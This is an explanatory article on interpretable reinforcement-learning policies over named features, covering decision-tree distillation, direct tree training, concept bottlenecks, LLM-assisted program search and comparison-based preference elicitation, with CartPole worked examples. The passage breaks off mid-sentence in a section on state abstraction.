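# Interpretable reinforcement-learning policies over named features, and how they help elicit preferences

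## What is an interpretable policy over named features, and what does it mean to elicit preferences?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn reward. The rule that maps each situation to an action is its policy. In most modern systems the policy is a neural network with thousands or millions of numerical parameters, and nobody can tell by reading them what the agent will do next. An interpretable policy is one that a person can read, such as a short decision tree, a list of rules, a small program or an equation, written in terms of named features like the angle of a pole or the distance to a ball. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers on making agents understandable and classifies 88 of them under interpretable policies.

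Named features also help with preference elicitation, which means choosing questions to ask a user and inferring from the answers what the user wants. If the policy or its goal is expressed in named features, the questions can be too, and so can the system's record of the answers, which the user can then read and dispute.

### The problem an agent faces

The usual mathematical description of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process, a bundle of five things written (S, A, T, R, γ). CartPole, a small simulated task, makes each of them concrete. A pole stands hinged on a cart, the cart runs along a frictionless track, and the agent must keep the pole up by pushing the cart. (The task is old: *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) traces it to a 1983 paper by Barto, Sutton and Anderson.)

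- S is the set of states, the situations the agent can be in. A CartPole state consists of four numbers: cart position, cart velocity, pole angle and the pole's angular velocity. These are its state features.
- A is the set of actions. CartPole has two, push left and push right.
- T is the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state once the agent has taken an action. In CartPole it is simulated mechanics. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend on the present state and action alone, whatever came before.
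- R is the reward function. CartPole pays one point for every time step survived.
- γ, the discount factor, sets how much later rewards count: a point that arrives t steps from now is worth γ^t. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, train with γ = 0.99, so a point 100 steps away counts for about 0.37.

A policy π assigns an action to every state, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total of discounted reward. It usually doesn't know T or R in advance, so it has to act and see what happens. An episode of CartPole starts with all four features within 0.05 of zero. In the version that *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes, an episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, when the cart gets 2.4 units from the centre, or after 200 steps. The newer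 version, CartPole-v1, allows up to 500 steps, so the best possible score is 500.

### The same choice as a tree and as a network

Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar (2025), in *BASIL*, used an evolutionary search to find a CartPole policy that fits in two comparisons. Drawn as a decision tree of depth two, with angles in radians and positive values to the right, it looks like this:

```
pole angle > -0.02 ?
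|-- no  --> push left
|-- yes --> angular velocity > -0.30 ?
            |-- no  --> push left
            |-- yes --> push right
```

In a state with cart position 0.10, cart velocity −0.20, pole angle 0.03 and angular velocity −0.20, the pole leans slightly to the right and is swinging slowly back to the left. The pole angle, 0.03, is greater than −0.02, so the path goes to the second comparison. The angular velocity, −0.20, is greater than −0.30, so the path ends at "push right". If the pole were swinging back faster, at −0.50, the path would end at "push left", which would slow the swing before the pole overshoots.

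This tree scored the full 500 in its test episodes. A reader can quickly see that it uses neither cart position nor cart velocity, so no branch responds when the cart nears the end of the track. That may never matter when the cart starts near the center, as it does in CartPole, but a user who planned to start it near the edge would know that it could run off the track.

By comparison, the kind of network that Vos and Verwer trained on the same task has two hidden layers of 64 units each. It takes the same four named features as input. Each unit in the first layer multiplies every feature by its own weight, adds the results and an offset, and squashes the sum with a function called tanh. Each unit in the second layer does the same with the 64 outputs of the first. Two final weighted sums give scores for "left" and "right", and the network picks the action with the higher score. It has 4,610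 parameters and does nearly 4,500 multiplications to choose each push.

So a readable policy needs both named features and a readable path from them to the action. In the network, the names stop helping after the first layer, where every unit already mixes all four features.

### What "interpretable" can mean

The word "interpretable" has no agreed definition, as Lipton (2016) complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. Two of the narrower terms he proposed in its place are still used, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts its models by them.

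A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. The CartPole tree easily meets this definition. Lipton noted that for trees, simulatability can refer to the size of the whole tree or to the length of one path through it, and the size can grow much faster than the path length. A balanced tree with 64 leaves has 63 comparisons, but tracing any one state takes only six, so a person could predict the action for each state without understanding the policy as a whole.

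Decomposability instead requires every input, parameter and step to have an intuitive meaning on its own. The features therefore need names, since Lipton's definition rules out models whose inputs are anonymous or heavily engineered. Shahnazari and colleagues print their rule with the labels s[2] and s[3], so a reader can only understand it as a statement about poles if they know what the third and fourth numbers stand for. Vos and Verwer chose environments with informative features and avoided image-based ones, where each feature is a single pixel and even a short tree could be meaningless to a reader.

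A policy can have one of these two properties without the other. Vos and Verwer also trained a 29-node tree for CartPoleSwingup, a harder variant of CartPole in which the pole starts out hanging down. They concede that the tree may be too large to take in whole, but its parts still make sense. The topmost comparisons split the track into three regions by cart position, at −0.897 and 0.912. In the left-hand region, the policy pushes the cart right unless the cart is moving left and the pole is both leaning far left and falling further left.

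No type of model guarantees either property. Lipton argued that a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list can be less transparent than a compact neural network. He was surely right, since a network with a single unit is just a weighted sum of four features, which anyone with a calculator can check. *Conservative Q-Improvement* (Roth, Topin and colleagues, 2019) describes a 1980s chess program whose decision tree explained the program in full but was so complex that chess experts had trouble following it.

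Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes models that people can read directly from black boxes that need a second model to explain them. The second model imitates most of the black box's behavior, but she argues that it can't imitate all of it, because a perfect imitation would make the black box redundant. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the reader can't tell which cases are wrong. On CartPole, such an explanation would be wrong about roughly 50 of the 500 pushes in a full run.

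A simple model fitted to another model's outputs can predict them fairly well while giving the wrong reasons for them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that the fitted model relied on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may well use only things like age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data.

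An explanation can easily misdescribe even a policy of two comparisons. In their commentary, Shahnazari and colleagues say their CartPole rule applies when the pole's angular velocity is positive. But the printed threshold is −0.30, so the rule also pushes right in the state traced earlier, where the angular velocity is −0.20. The commentary was added afterwards, and anyone can catch its slight error by checking it against the rule, which would not be possible if the policy were a network with no readable rule.

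In reinforcement learning, a decision tree can be either an interpretable policy or an explanation of an opaque one, a distinction Rudin draws. Many methods use distillation, which trains a network first and then fits a tree to imitate it. If the network still chooses the actions, the tree is only an explanation and may be unfaithful to the network. If the tree replaces the network, the tree is the policy, and any disagreement between the two matters only for how well the tree performs. Roth and colleagues stress that their tree is itself the policy that performs the task. By Saulières's count, 54 of the 88 works learn a single readable policy and 34 fit a readable surrogate to an opaque one.

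Lipton is more favorable than Rudin to explanations added to a model afterwards. He says they can carry useful information without affecting the model's performance, although he too warns that they can be plausible but misleading. Rudin argues that making a model interpretable often doesn't reduce its performance. However, her examples are predictions from structured data in criminal justice, medicine and power grids, which differ from the problem of an agent that acts hundreds of times in a row. Her argument about faithfulness applies directly to such an agent, but her optimism about performance needs separate evidence.

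### Three places for a name

A system can attach names to the state, to the policy as a whole, or to the reward. Cart position, for example, can appear in all three, but its role differs in each.

When cart position is a state feature, the policy reads it before acting, as in the topmost comparisons of the swing-up tree. Names for state features let a user learn what triggers each action and state corrections of the form "in this situation, do that". Roth and colleagues imagine a household robot whose owner goes on a diet. The owner opens the robot's settings, finds the relevant branch of the policy and changes it, which is quicker than waiting for the robot to learn the new habit. However, the owner can't tell from the branch how the change will affect meals over a week.

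A policy attribute describes the whole policy. The cart's average distance from the centre over an episode is one, and so is the plain fact of whether the policy ever reads cart position. Nobody can find the average by inspecting a single node. Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences*, make the general point that some properties do not break down into local pieces: a limit on the number of nodes in a tree is not equivalent to any set of limits on its branches, and fairness is usually an average over all the paths. At this level a user can learn how candidate policies differ overall, and can state trade-offs between them. Their illustration is a lender choosing a policy for approving loans, with a weight of 0.3 on approval rate and 0.8 on fairness. They read this as a lender who puts fairness ahead of approvals. (That reading holds only if the two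 attributes are on comparable scales. Record fairness in percentage points instead of fractions and the same preference gets a weight of 0.008.)

A named feature in the reward is something the agent is rewarded for. CartPoleSwingup rewards the agent according to how upright the pole is and how close the cart stays to the centre of the screen, so closeness to the centre is a reward feature. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) describes the general approach of writing the reward as a sum of meaningful terms, such as one for uprightness and one for centring: R(s, a) = R₁(s, a) + R₂(s, a) + …. These terms show a user what training pushes the agent towards, and the user can say how much an outcome is worth without knowing how to achieve it. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) presents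 a method for learning a readable reward of this kind from people's preferences.

These places are easy to confuse, but the differences between them matter. The depth-two CartPole tree doesn't use cart position, yet the episode ends if the cart runs off the track, so cart position still affects the policy's score. A designer can write a readable reward and train an opaque network on it. And a policy that is easy to read may optimize a reward that leaves out much of what its user cares about.

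### Asking people what they want

The most direct way to elicit a preference would be to ask for a number: how good is this policy, from 0 to 100? Most systems ask a humbler question, namely which of two options the user prefers. To learn from the answers, a system needs some account of how they relate to what the user really wants, given that people are inconsistent. The standard account is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each option has a utility u, a number for how much the user values it, and that

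P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u_A − u_B))).

The parameter β, which researchers often call a rationality coefficient, measures how reliably the user picks the option with the higher utility. At β = 0 the user is equally likely to pick either option, and as β grows, the user comes closer to picking the higher-utility option every time.

Take the lender's weights again and treat utility as a weighted sum of the attributes, as Milani and colleagues do. Suppose that policy A has an approval rate of 0.6 and a fairness score of 0.9, and that policy B has 0.9 and 0.5. Then

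u_A = 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.90
u_B = 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.67

and the difference is 0.23. With β = 5 the probability that the lender chooses A is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.15)), or about 0.76. With β = 1 it drops to 0.56, so close to chance that a single answer would teach the system very little.

The formula depends only on the product of β and the difference in utility, so the predicted answers stay the same if we double every weight and halve β, or if we add the same constant to every utility. We can therefore learn from comparisons that a user cares two to three times as much about fairness as about approvals, but not how much the user cares about either on an absolute scale.

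One reason to ask people for comparisons instead of scores, which seem to contain much more information, is that people find exact values hard to produce. *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem* (2013) builds its whole procedure from yes-or-no questions for this reason. Scores are also poorly calibrated. One person may give a 70 where another would give a 50, and the same person may grow stricter as a session goes on.

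*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports experiments with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, with 100 workers per task. The researchers randomly assigned workers to give numbers or compare pairs, then converted the numbers into orderings to measure both groups' errors the same way. The workers who compared pairs made fewer errors and finished faster in all seven tasks. For distances between cities, the error rate was 17% for comparisons and 46% for scores, and the median times were 84 and 305 seconds. These results suggest that people don't compare two things by scoring each in their heads, because then the two groups should have done about equally well.

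Unlike city distances, preferences have no right answers. The two tasks closest to preference elicitation were rating advertising taglines and rating the relevance of search results, where "error" meant how often workers disagreed with one another. Comparing had a much smaller advantage in error on these tasks, at 29% against 31% for taglines and 22% against 27% for search results. Its advantage in time held up better, at 251 seconds against 342 for taglines and 105 against 185 for search results. For matters of taste, the case for comparing therefore rests more on speed and ease than on accuracy.

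However, a comparison yields only a single bit of information, while a score can take a hundred values. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend comparisons only when their noise is low enough, and suggest checking this by trying both methods on a few questions with known answers. That check is hard to do for preferences, because what somebody wants is rarely known in advance.

If utility is a weighted sum of named attributes, a system only has to learn one preference weight per attribute, and an answer about two trees also bears on every other tree. Without this structure, it would have to learn a separate utility for each of endlessly many possible policies, which would be hopeless at one bit per question. The lender's preferences come down to two numbers, which the lender can inspect and reject. Milani and colleagues acknowledge that this approach assumes the chosen attributes capture everything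 about a policy that matters to the user.

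## How is such a policy trained?

Most reinforcement-learning systems train their policy by gradient descent. The agent acts for a while, then the algorithm works out how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the chance of the actions that led to high reward, and shifts every parameter a little to make those actions more likely. This works for a neural network because its output changes smoothly with its parameters.

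A tree's output doesn't change smoothly as its thresholds change. If the first threshold of the CartPole tree moves from −0.02 to −0.021, the tree acts the same except in the few states whose pole angle lies between those two numbers. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere, and an algorithm that follows the slope can't learn where the threshold should go. At the threshold itself, the action jumps from one push to the other, so the slope is undefined. Choosing which feature to compare is even harder, because there is nothing halfway between "pole angle" and "cart position". Every if-statement in a program raises the same problem. Vos and Verwer give this discontinuity as the reason trees are so hard to optimize for reinforcement learning.

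Researchers train these policies in four main ways. They train a neural network and then train a decision tree to imitate it, train the tree directly from reward, use a network to feed inputs to the readable part of the policy, or search through programs without using gradients.

### Copying a trained network

The simplest form of distillation is behavior cloning. An expert, usually a trained network, performs the task while the system records each state and the expert's action. A standard algorithm called CART then fits a decision tree that predicts the action from the state. CART needs no gradients because it tries many comparisons for splitting the data, keeps the one that best separates the actions, and repeats this on each side of the split.

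Cloning goes wrong because the tree learns from states the expert visited but has to act in the states its own actions lead to. An expert that balances the pole well rarely lets it lean far, so the data contain few examples of how to recover. One mistake takes the tree into unfamiliar states, where it is likely to make another. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a policy that errs with probability ε on the expert's states can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. With 200 steps and one error per thousand states, that is up to 40 mistakes, compared with 0.2 if errors didn't compound. The paper also points to problems where the number of extra mistakes does grow with T².

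Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It repeats four steps:

1. Let the current student policy act for some episodes. (In the first round there is no student yet, so the expert acts.)
2. Label every state visited with the action the expert would have taken there.
3. Add these labelled states to the ones from earlier rounds.
4. Fit a new student to the whole collection.

If an early student lets the pole lean too far, the next training set includes that leaning pole and the expert's action for correcting it. At the end, the system keeps the student that did best in validation. Ross and colleagues prove that the student then does worse than the expert by at most about uTε, where ε is now the student's error rate on the kinds of states it reaches itself, and u is the most harm a single wrong action can do if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can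 recover from any mistake, u is small and the gap grows only in proportion to T.

But in CartPole one wrong push at a bad moment can drop the pole and forfeit all later reward, so u can be as large as T, and the bound is back to T². Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, make this point and respond to it with an algorithm called VIPER. (The general version, for students that needn't be trees, is Q-DAgger.) VIPER keeps DAgger's loop but gives each state a weight before refitting the tree:

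w(s) = V(s) − min_a Q(s, a).

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the expert would collect if it took action a in state s and then followed its usual policy, and V(s) is the total if it takes the action its policy chooses in s. The weight is therefore the reward the expert would lose by taking the worst action in that state.

Suppose 100 steps remain and the pole is upright and nearly still. The expert pushes right, for an expected 100 points. Pushing left is worth 99, because the expert almost always recovers, so the state's weight is 100 − 99 = 1. Now suppose the pole leans far to the right and is still falling. Pushing right is again worth 100 points, but pushing left earns only two before the episode ends, so the weight is 100 − 2 = 98. If the data contain 98 calm states and one dangerous one, the dangerous state is about 1% of what DAgger trains on. VIPER samples its training examples in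 proportion to their weights, so the dangerous state makes up 98 / (98 + 98), or half, of what the tree learns from. A small tree can make only a few comparisons, and this weighting leads it to use them on the states where a wrong action loses the most points.

Bastani and colleagues use a toy corridor to show that counting a student's disagreements with the expert can be badly misleading. The expert walks left and, just before the end, steps down to collect a reward of T. A student that always goes left disagrees with the expert in only one state, but it misses the step down and earns nothing. A student that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere, but it earns nearly as much as the expert from a second reward at the other end. Counting disagreements therefore favors the first student, while weighting each disagreement by the reward it loses favors the second.

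On a version of Atari Pong with named features such as ball position and paddle velocity, VIPER found a 769-node tree with a perfect score of 21, while DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459. On a cart-pole task, VIPER got a perfect score with a tree of one comparison and two leaves. But on half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, its tree had 9,757 nodes, too many for a person to read. Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly so that software could verify them, and such sizes may be tolerable for that purpose. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) adds that VIPER's trees, though smaller than DAgger's, still don't strike the best available balance between size and performance.

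The proofs for Q-DAgger need a convex loss, which trees don't have, so VIPER is a heuristic. The best evidence that the loop works is experimental. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) distilled existing expert networks into roughly 40,000 small policies, including trees, linear rules and small networks. DAgger clearly beat cloning on classic control tasks and simulated robots, and Q-DAgger did best on Atari games with object features. The students almost always matched their experts on the classic control tasks, but on average did not match them on the robots or the Atari games.

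### Letting the tree learn from reward

In distillation, the expert is trained without accounting for what a small tree can express, and weighting can't fix this. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* tests this weakness with PotholeWorld, a road of 50 units with three lanes. The first lane has no potholes but gives 10% less reward. The other two give full reward, minus 5 points for each pothole hit. A good expert weaves between lanes, which takes many comparisons of position. A tree with only a few comparisons can't weave accurately and would score higher by staying in the first lane, for about 45 points, but VIPER's shallow trees still imitate the weaving and hit potholes.

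One alternative is to grow the tree while the agent learns. Conservative Q-Improvement, a method by Roth and colleagues, starts with a single leaf that covers every state. Each leaf stores an estimate of Q for each action, along with estimates for the two leaves that each candidate split would create. The value of a split is the sum of the estimated gains on its two sides, each weighted by how often the agent ends up there. If the agent spends 40% of its time in a leaf, and a split would divide that time evenly with gains of 10 and 4, the split is worth 0.4 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4) = 2.8.

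The tree splits only if this value exceeds a threshold, which shrinks slightly at every step without a split and jumps back up after each split. In the configuration with the highest reward, the threshold started at 10 and shrank by a factor of 0.9999 per step, so a split with a value of 2.8 could happen only after about 12,700 steps. The delay gives better splits time to emerge. On a simulated robot-navigation task, the resulting trees had about a tenth as many nodes as those of an earlier tree-growing method and earned more reward. However, the method never undoes a split, so a bad early choice stays in the tree.

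*Iterative Bounding MDPs* instead keeps the neural network and changes the task. The agent gets extra actions, each of which compares one feature with a number. The policy's only input is a lower and an upper bound on each feature, which these comparisons narrow. *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs* (2023) gives an example with two features scaled to lie between 0 and 1. At first the bounds on both are 0 and 1. The agent compares the second feature with 0.5. The feature's true value is 0.23, so its upper bound drops to 0.5. The agent can then make another comparison or take a real action. Taking a real action resets all the bounds.

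Because the network's choice depends only on past comparisons, its behavior is already a decision tree. A program extracts the tree by first feeding the network the widest bounds. If the network outputs a comparison, the program records it as a node and repeats the process for both possible outcomes. If the network outputs a real action, the program records it as a leaf. The finished tree matches the network's behavior exactly, so the network is no longer needed. A small penalty for each comparison during training favors short trees.

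After every real action, the policy returns to the widest bounds, which carry no information about how well the task is going. The method therefore trains a second network that receives the full state and estimates future reward, and uses it only during training. In PrereqWorld, a simulated production task, the method matched VIPER's reward with trees about four levels deep instead of six. In PotholeWorld, its best version averaged 49.2 points against VIPER's 46.3. Another version, trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for neural-network policies, averaged 45.4 with a tree about one level deep. Staying in the first lane scores roughly the same, so this version seems to have learned little more than that. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, object that the altered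 task is harder to learn than the original, which limits the method to very simple problems.

Differentiable trees, also called soft trees, leave the task unchanged and instead smooth the tree so that it can be trained with gradients. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (Silva, Killian and colleagues, 2019) trains such trees. Each node takes a weighted sum of all the features, subtracts a threshold and passes the result through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that returns a number between 0 and 1. The state then goes partly down both branches, and the output blends all the leaves. A soft tree trains well but is hard to read, so the last step is to harden it. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) describes how: each sigmoid becomes a yes-or-no decision, each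 node keeps only the feature with the largest weight, with its threshold rescaled to match, and each leaf keeps only its top action.

Hardening can change what the policy does. Suppose a soft node gives the pole angle a weight of 1 and the angular velocity a weight of 0.8, and favors pushing right when the weighted sum is above a threshold of 0. With an angle of 0.03 and an angular velocity of −0.20, the sum is 0.03 − 0.16 = −0.13, so the node favors pushing left. The hardened node keeps only the angle, and since 0.03 is above 0, it pushes right.

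Marton and colleagues measured the loss in performance on five standard control tasks and compared the results with those of distillation and their own method, SYMPOL. The table gives the average reward over 25 test episodes, where higher is better.

| Policy | CartPole | Acrobot | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 500 | −72 | 241 | 95 | −191 |
| Soft tree, before hardening | 500 | −77 | −124 | −4 | −310 |
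| Soft tree, after hardening | 128 | −205 | −221 | −10 | −1343 |
| Distilled tree, depth 5 | 446 | −97 | −197 | 97 | −1251 |
| Distilled tree, depth 8 | 476 | −75 | −150 | 96 | −854 |
| SYMPOL | 500 | −80 | −57 | 94 | −323 |

The soft tree's drop on CartPole, from 500 to 128, comes entirely from hardening. The *Natural Language Specification* paper, however, cites Silva and colleagues for the view that hardening need not reduce performance. The two are compatible, because a soft tree that already relies on one feature per node loses little when hardened, but nothing in the training forces a tree to end up that way.

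SYMPOL avoids the problem by never softening the tree. Each node stores a score and a threshold for every feature. When the tree acts, each node uses only its highest-scoring feature and rounds the comparison to 0 or 1, so the tree remains an ordinary one throughout training. The gradient step ignores the rounding, a technique called a straight-through operator. For example, with a pole angle of 0.03 and a threshold of −0.02, the difference is 0.05 and the sigmoid gives 0.512, which rounds to 1. The slope of the rounded output is zero, so the algorithm uses the unrounded slope, about 0.25, to decide how to move the threshold. Because this is the slope of a function the tree doesn't compute, a step isn't guaranteed to help, but in practice it often does.

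Training a tree is also less stable than training a neural network, since a change to the top comparison can send most states down different paths. Marton and colleagues therefore collect more experience between updates as training goes on. They also use a full neural network to estimate future reward during training. The policy stays readable because this network never chooses an action. The final trees averaged about 50 nodes. *Mitigating Information Loss* tests SYMPOL mostly with PPO, and *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) argues that it should work with any gradient-based method.

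The margins deserve some caution because SYMPOL's inventors ran this comparison and used a simplified VIPER as their distillation baseline, although they found that the full VIPER performs similarly for small trees. The Lunar Lander result is more informative, since SYMPOL's −57 beats every other tree but is still almost 300 points below the network. Marton and colleagues acknowledge that trees which compare one feature at a time may not suit tasks governed by physics. Such trees do better in grid worlds, where features are categories, and on one of those SYMPOL beat the network by 0.95 to 0.76.

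### Turning pixels into concepts

All of these methods assume that the state is a short list of named numbers, but a camera produces pixels. A concept bottleneck first uses a predictor, usually a neural network, to turn the image x into named concepts, c = g(x). The policy then picks an action from the concepts alone, a = π(c). Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020 for ordinary prediction tasks, and Delfosse and colleagues later applied it to Atari games in agents called SCoBots. In the standard version, people choose the concepts and supply labelled examples to train the predictor. The policy can then be a tree trained by any of the methods above.

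Unlike an ordinary network, this design lets an operator correct a misread feature. Suppose a camera watches the CartPole, and the predictor reports a pole angle of −0.05 when the real angle is 0.03. If the angular velocity is −0.20, the two-comparison tree pushes left. An operator who notices the misreading can replace −0.05 with 0.03, and the tree then pushes right. This works without changing the policy because the policy gets information from the image only through the predicted features. The correction lasts only one step, and the predictor will repeat the error unless somebody retrains it. If the predictor misreads the cart's position, correcting that reading wouldn't change the action, because this tree doesn't use cart position.

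In *Prism*, Pravetz (2026) tested how often changing a concept changes the action, using a 7×7 Go board. His system sorts board positions into 64 clusters and lets the policy use only the cluster number. Overriding the cluster changed the chosen move in 69.4% of 2,500 trials, so the policy does depend on the cluster. The restriction didn't hurt performance, with a win rate of 99.1% compared with 98.5% for the unrestricted network.

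However, these clusters have no names, so someone could print the whole policy as a 64-row table and still not know what row 16 means. The win rates are also weaker evidence than they look, because a degenerate policy that played the same move in every position beat the same opponent 97.2% of the time. On Atari Breakout, the method did no better than random play. Pravetz concludes that it suits only tasks whose situations fall naturally into discrete types.

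### Searching for programs

Programs can do arithmetic on several features at once, so they suit physical tasks better than one-feature comparisons do. This line of work starts with *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018), which distilled a network into a program written in a small language designed for the purpose. Bastani and colleagues noted at the time that neural networks outperformed these programs even on cart-pole. Another limitation is that somebody has to design the language, and the search can only find programs that the language can express.

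Language models remove that restriction, because they can write ordinary Python. *Multimodal LLM-Assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called MLES, which keeps a pool of 16 candidate programs. In each round, MLES picks some of them, favoring those with high scores, and gives a language model their code, a short description of the idea behind each, and images of how each one behaved. If the images show a lander drifting sideways, for example, the model might revise the program to correct the drift. The system then runs the new program, scores it, and keeps the best 16, so the search needs only scores and no gradient.

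On Lunar Lander, where a score above 1 means a safe landing in every case, MLES scored 0.82 in new test episodes, against 0.85 for PPO with the same number of training episodes. On Car Racing, where 100 means finishing every track, it scored 96.4 against PPO's 94.5. Both searches began with a hand-written program in the pool, which scored 0.65 on Lunar Lander and 18 on Car Racing. Without a starting program, the same model (GPT-4o-mini) reached 0.67 on the Lunar Lander training cases, compared with 1.09 with one. The newer GPT-5-mini reached 1.01 from scratch and scored 100 on Car Racing, so the starting program seems to matter less as models improve.

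MLES also wrote a program for CartPole. The heart of it, with the variables renamed, is a single sum:

```
signal = 60  * pole angle
       + 3.5 * angular velocity   (x 1.8 if the lean is growing)
       + 1.0 * cart position
       + 0.8 * cart velocity
       + 0.6 if the last push was right, - 0.6 if it was left

signal > 0: push right        signal < 0: push left
```

Further rules adjust the signal when the pole leans far or the cart nears the end of the track, a case that the two-comparison tree ignores. In the state traced earlier (position 0.10, velocity −0.20, angle 0.03, angular velocity −0.20), the first four terms add up to 1.8 − 0.7 + 0.1 − 0.16 = 1.04, so the program, like the tree, pushes right regardless of its last push. If the angular velocity is −0.50 instead, the four terms add up to −0.01, so the direction depends on the program's last push, whereas the tree would always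 push left. The program's output is easy enough to calculate by hand, but its behavior is harder to summarize in a sentence.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code Evolution for Control*, ran a similar search on Lunar Lander with GPT-4o. Their best program has 59 lines and divides the descent into three bands of altitude. It fires the main engine only if the lander falls faster than 1.0 in the top band, 0.5 in the middle band, or 0.2 near the ground. It landed successfully 70% of the time, against 60% for PPO with a similar amount of simulated experience, but its average reward was 144 against PPO's 214. The higher success rate may not mean much, because the search scored each program on ten episodes, and if the success rates also come from ten episodes, the difference is one landing. Guo and colleagues also report no spread for this run, and shorter searches with the same method varied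 a lot, with an average reward of 67. Still, 144 is far above the −57 that SYMPOL's trees scored on the same task. The set-ups differ, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the idea that arithmetic helps with physics.

### Is the readable policy the one that runs?

Every one of these methods can produce a readable policy, provided that the designer deploys the readable object and discards whatever trained it. The methods differ in whether training optimized that object or something else.

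| Method | What earns the reward in training | The readable policy is | Opaque part left at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger, VIPER | A network | An approximation of the network | None, if the tree replaces the network |
| Hardened soft tree | A soft tree | An approximation of the soft tree | None |
| Conservative Q-Improvement, SYMPOL | The tree | The trained policy itself | None |
| Iterative bounding MDPs | A network limited to comparisons | An exact rewriting of the network | None |
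| Concept bottleneck | A policy over predicted concepts | Exact from concepts to action, if that stage is readable | The predictor |
| MLES, *Code Evolution for Control* | The program | The trained policy itself | None |

An approximation isn't necessarily a worse policy, but we learn little about it by testing the original. Bastani and colleagues distilled a network that played a toy version of Pong perfectly into a 31-node tree, which also got a perfect score in testing. Verification software then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree's paddle oscillates and can miss the ball. The network didn't have this fault, but it may well have had others that nobody could find.

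When a policy is a program, the code is exact but the text describing it may not be, as with the commentary on the two-comparison CartPole rule. In the best Lunar Lander program from Hu and colleagues, a comment describes the left engine as having increased sensitivity. The hand-written starting program fired that engine when a correction signal passed 0.05, and the evolved program fires it when the signal passes 0.15. The evolved program also multiplies tilt by 1.6 instead of 0.5, so it reacts to tilt at about the same point as before (0.094 radians off target instead of 0.1). It is less sensitive to spin, which must reach a rate of 0.125 instead of 0.05 to fire the engine. The comment may have been true of some intermediate version.

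## Which state features should a policy be given, and what is lost if they are wrong?

A policy has to act the same way in any two states that its features describe identically. If those states need different actions, the policy will get at least one of them wrong, no matter how long it trains. For example, the two-comparison CartPole tree treats a cart at the centre the same as one near the edge.

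A state abstraction is a rule for grouping states. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) treats a set of yes-or-no concepts as a state abstraction, since states with the same answers fall into the same group. Its example has four numbered states in a loop. The agent can move left, move right or stay, and it earns one point per step in states 1 and 3 and nothing in states 2 and 4. The agent's policy can read only one concept, either "the state's number is even" or "the state's number is divisible by three".

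With a discount factor of 0.9, a point at every step forever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. The best policy stays in the odd states, which are worth 10, and moves in the even ones, which are worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. A policy given the parity concept can do this. The other concept singles out state 3 and merges states 1, 2 and 4, so a policy given that concept has to take the same action in all three. The best such policy keeps moving in one direction until it reaches state 3.

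| State | Reward per step | Best action | Value with parity | Value with divisible-by-three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | stay | 10 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 0 | move | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 1 | stay | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 0 | move | 9 | 8.19 |
| Average | | | 9.5 | 9.07 |

The loss comes from state 1, where the policy should stay but moves on. State 4 loses value too, because the route from there to state 3 runs through state 1. Raman and colleagues round the averages to 9.5 and 9.1.

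### Measuring what a merger costs

To compare concept sets in larger tasks, Raman and colleagues define the Q-distance between two states as the largest difference between their Q-values for any one action:

D(s, s′) = max_a |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|.

In state 1, staying is worth 10. In state 2, staying earns nothing now and 9 from the next step on, which is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Moving right is worth 9.1 in state 1 and 9 in state 2. The Q-distance between the two states is the larger of the differences for the two actions, which is 1.9. The abstraction error ε of a concept set is the largest Q-distance between any two states it merges. ε is 1.9 for the divisible-by-three concept and 0 for parity, because parity merges only states with identical Q-values.

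Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, proved that the best policy for the merged states loses at most

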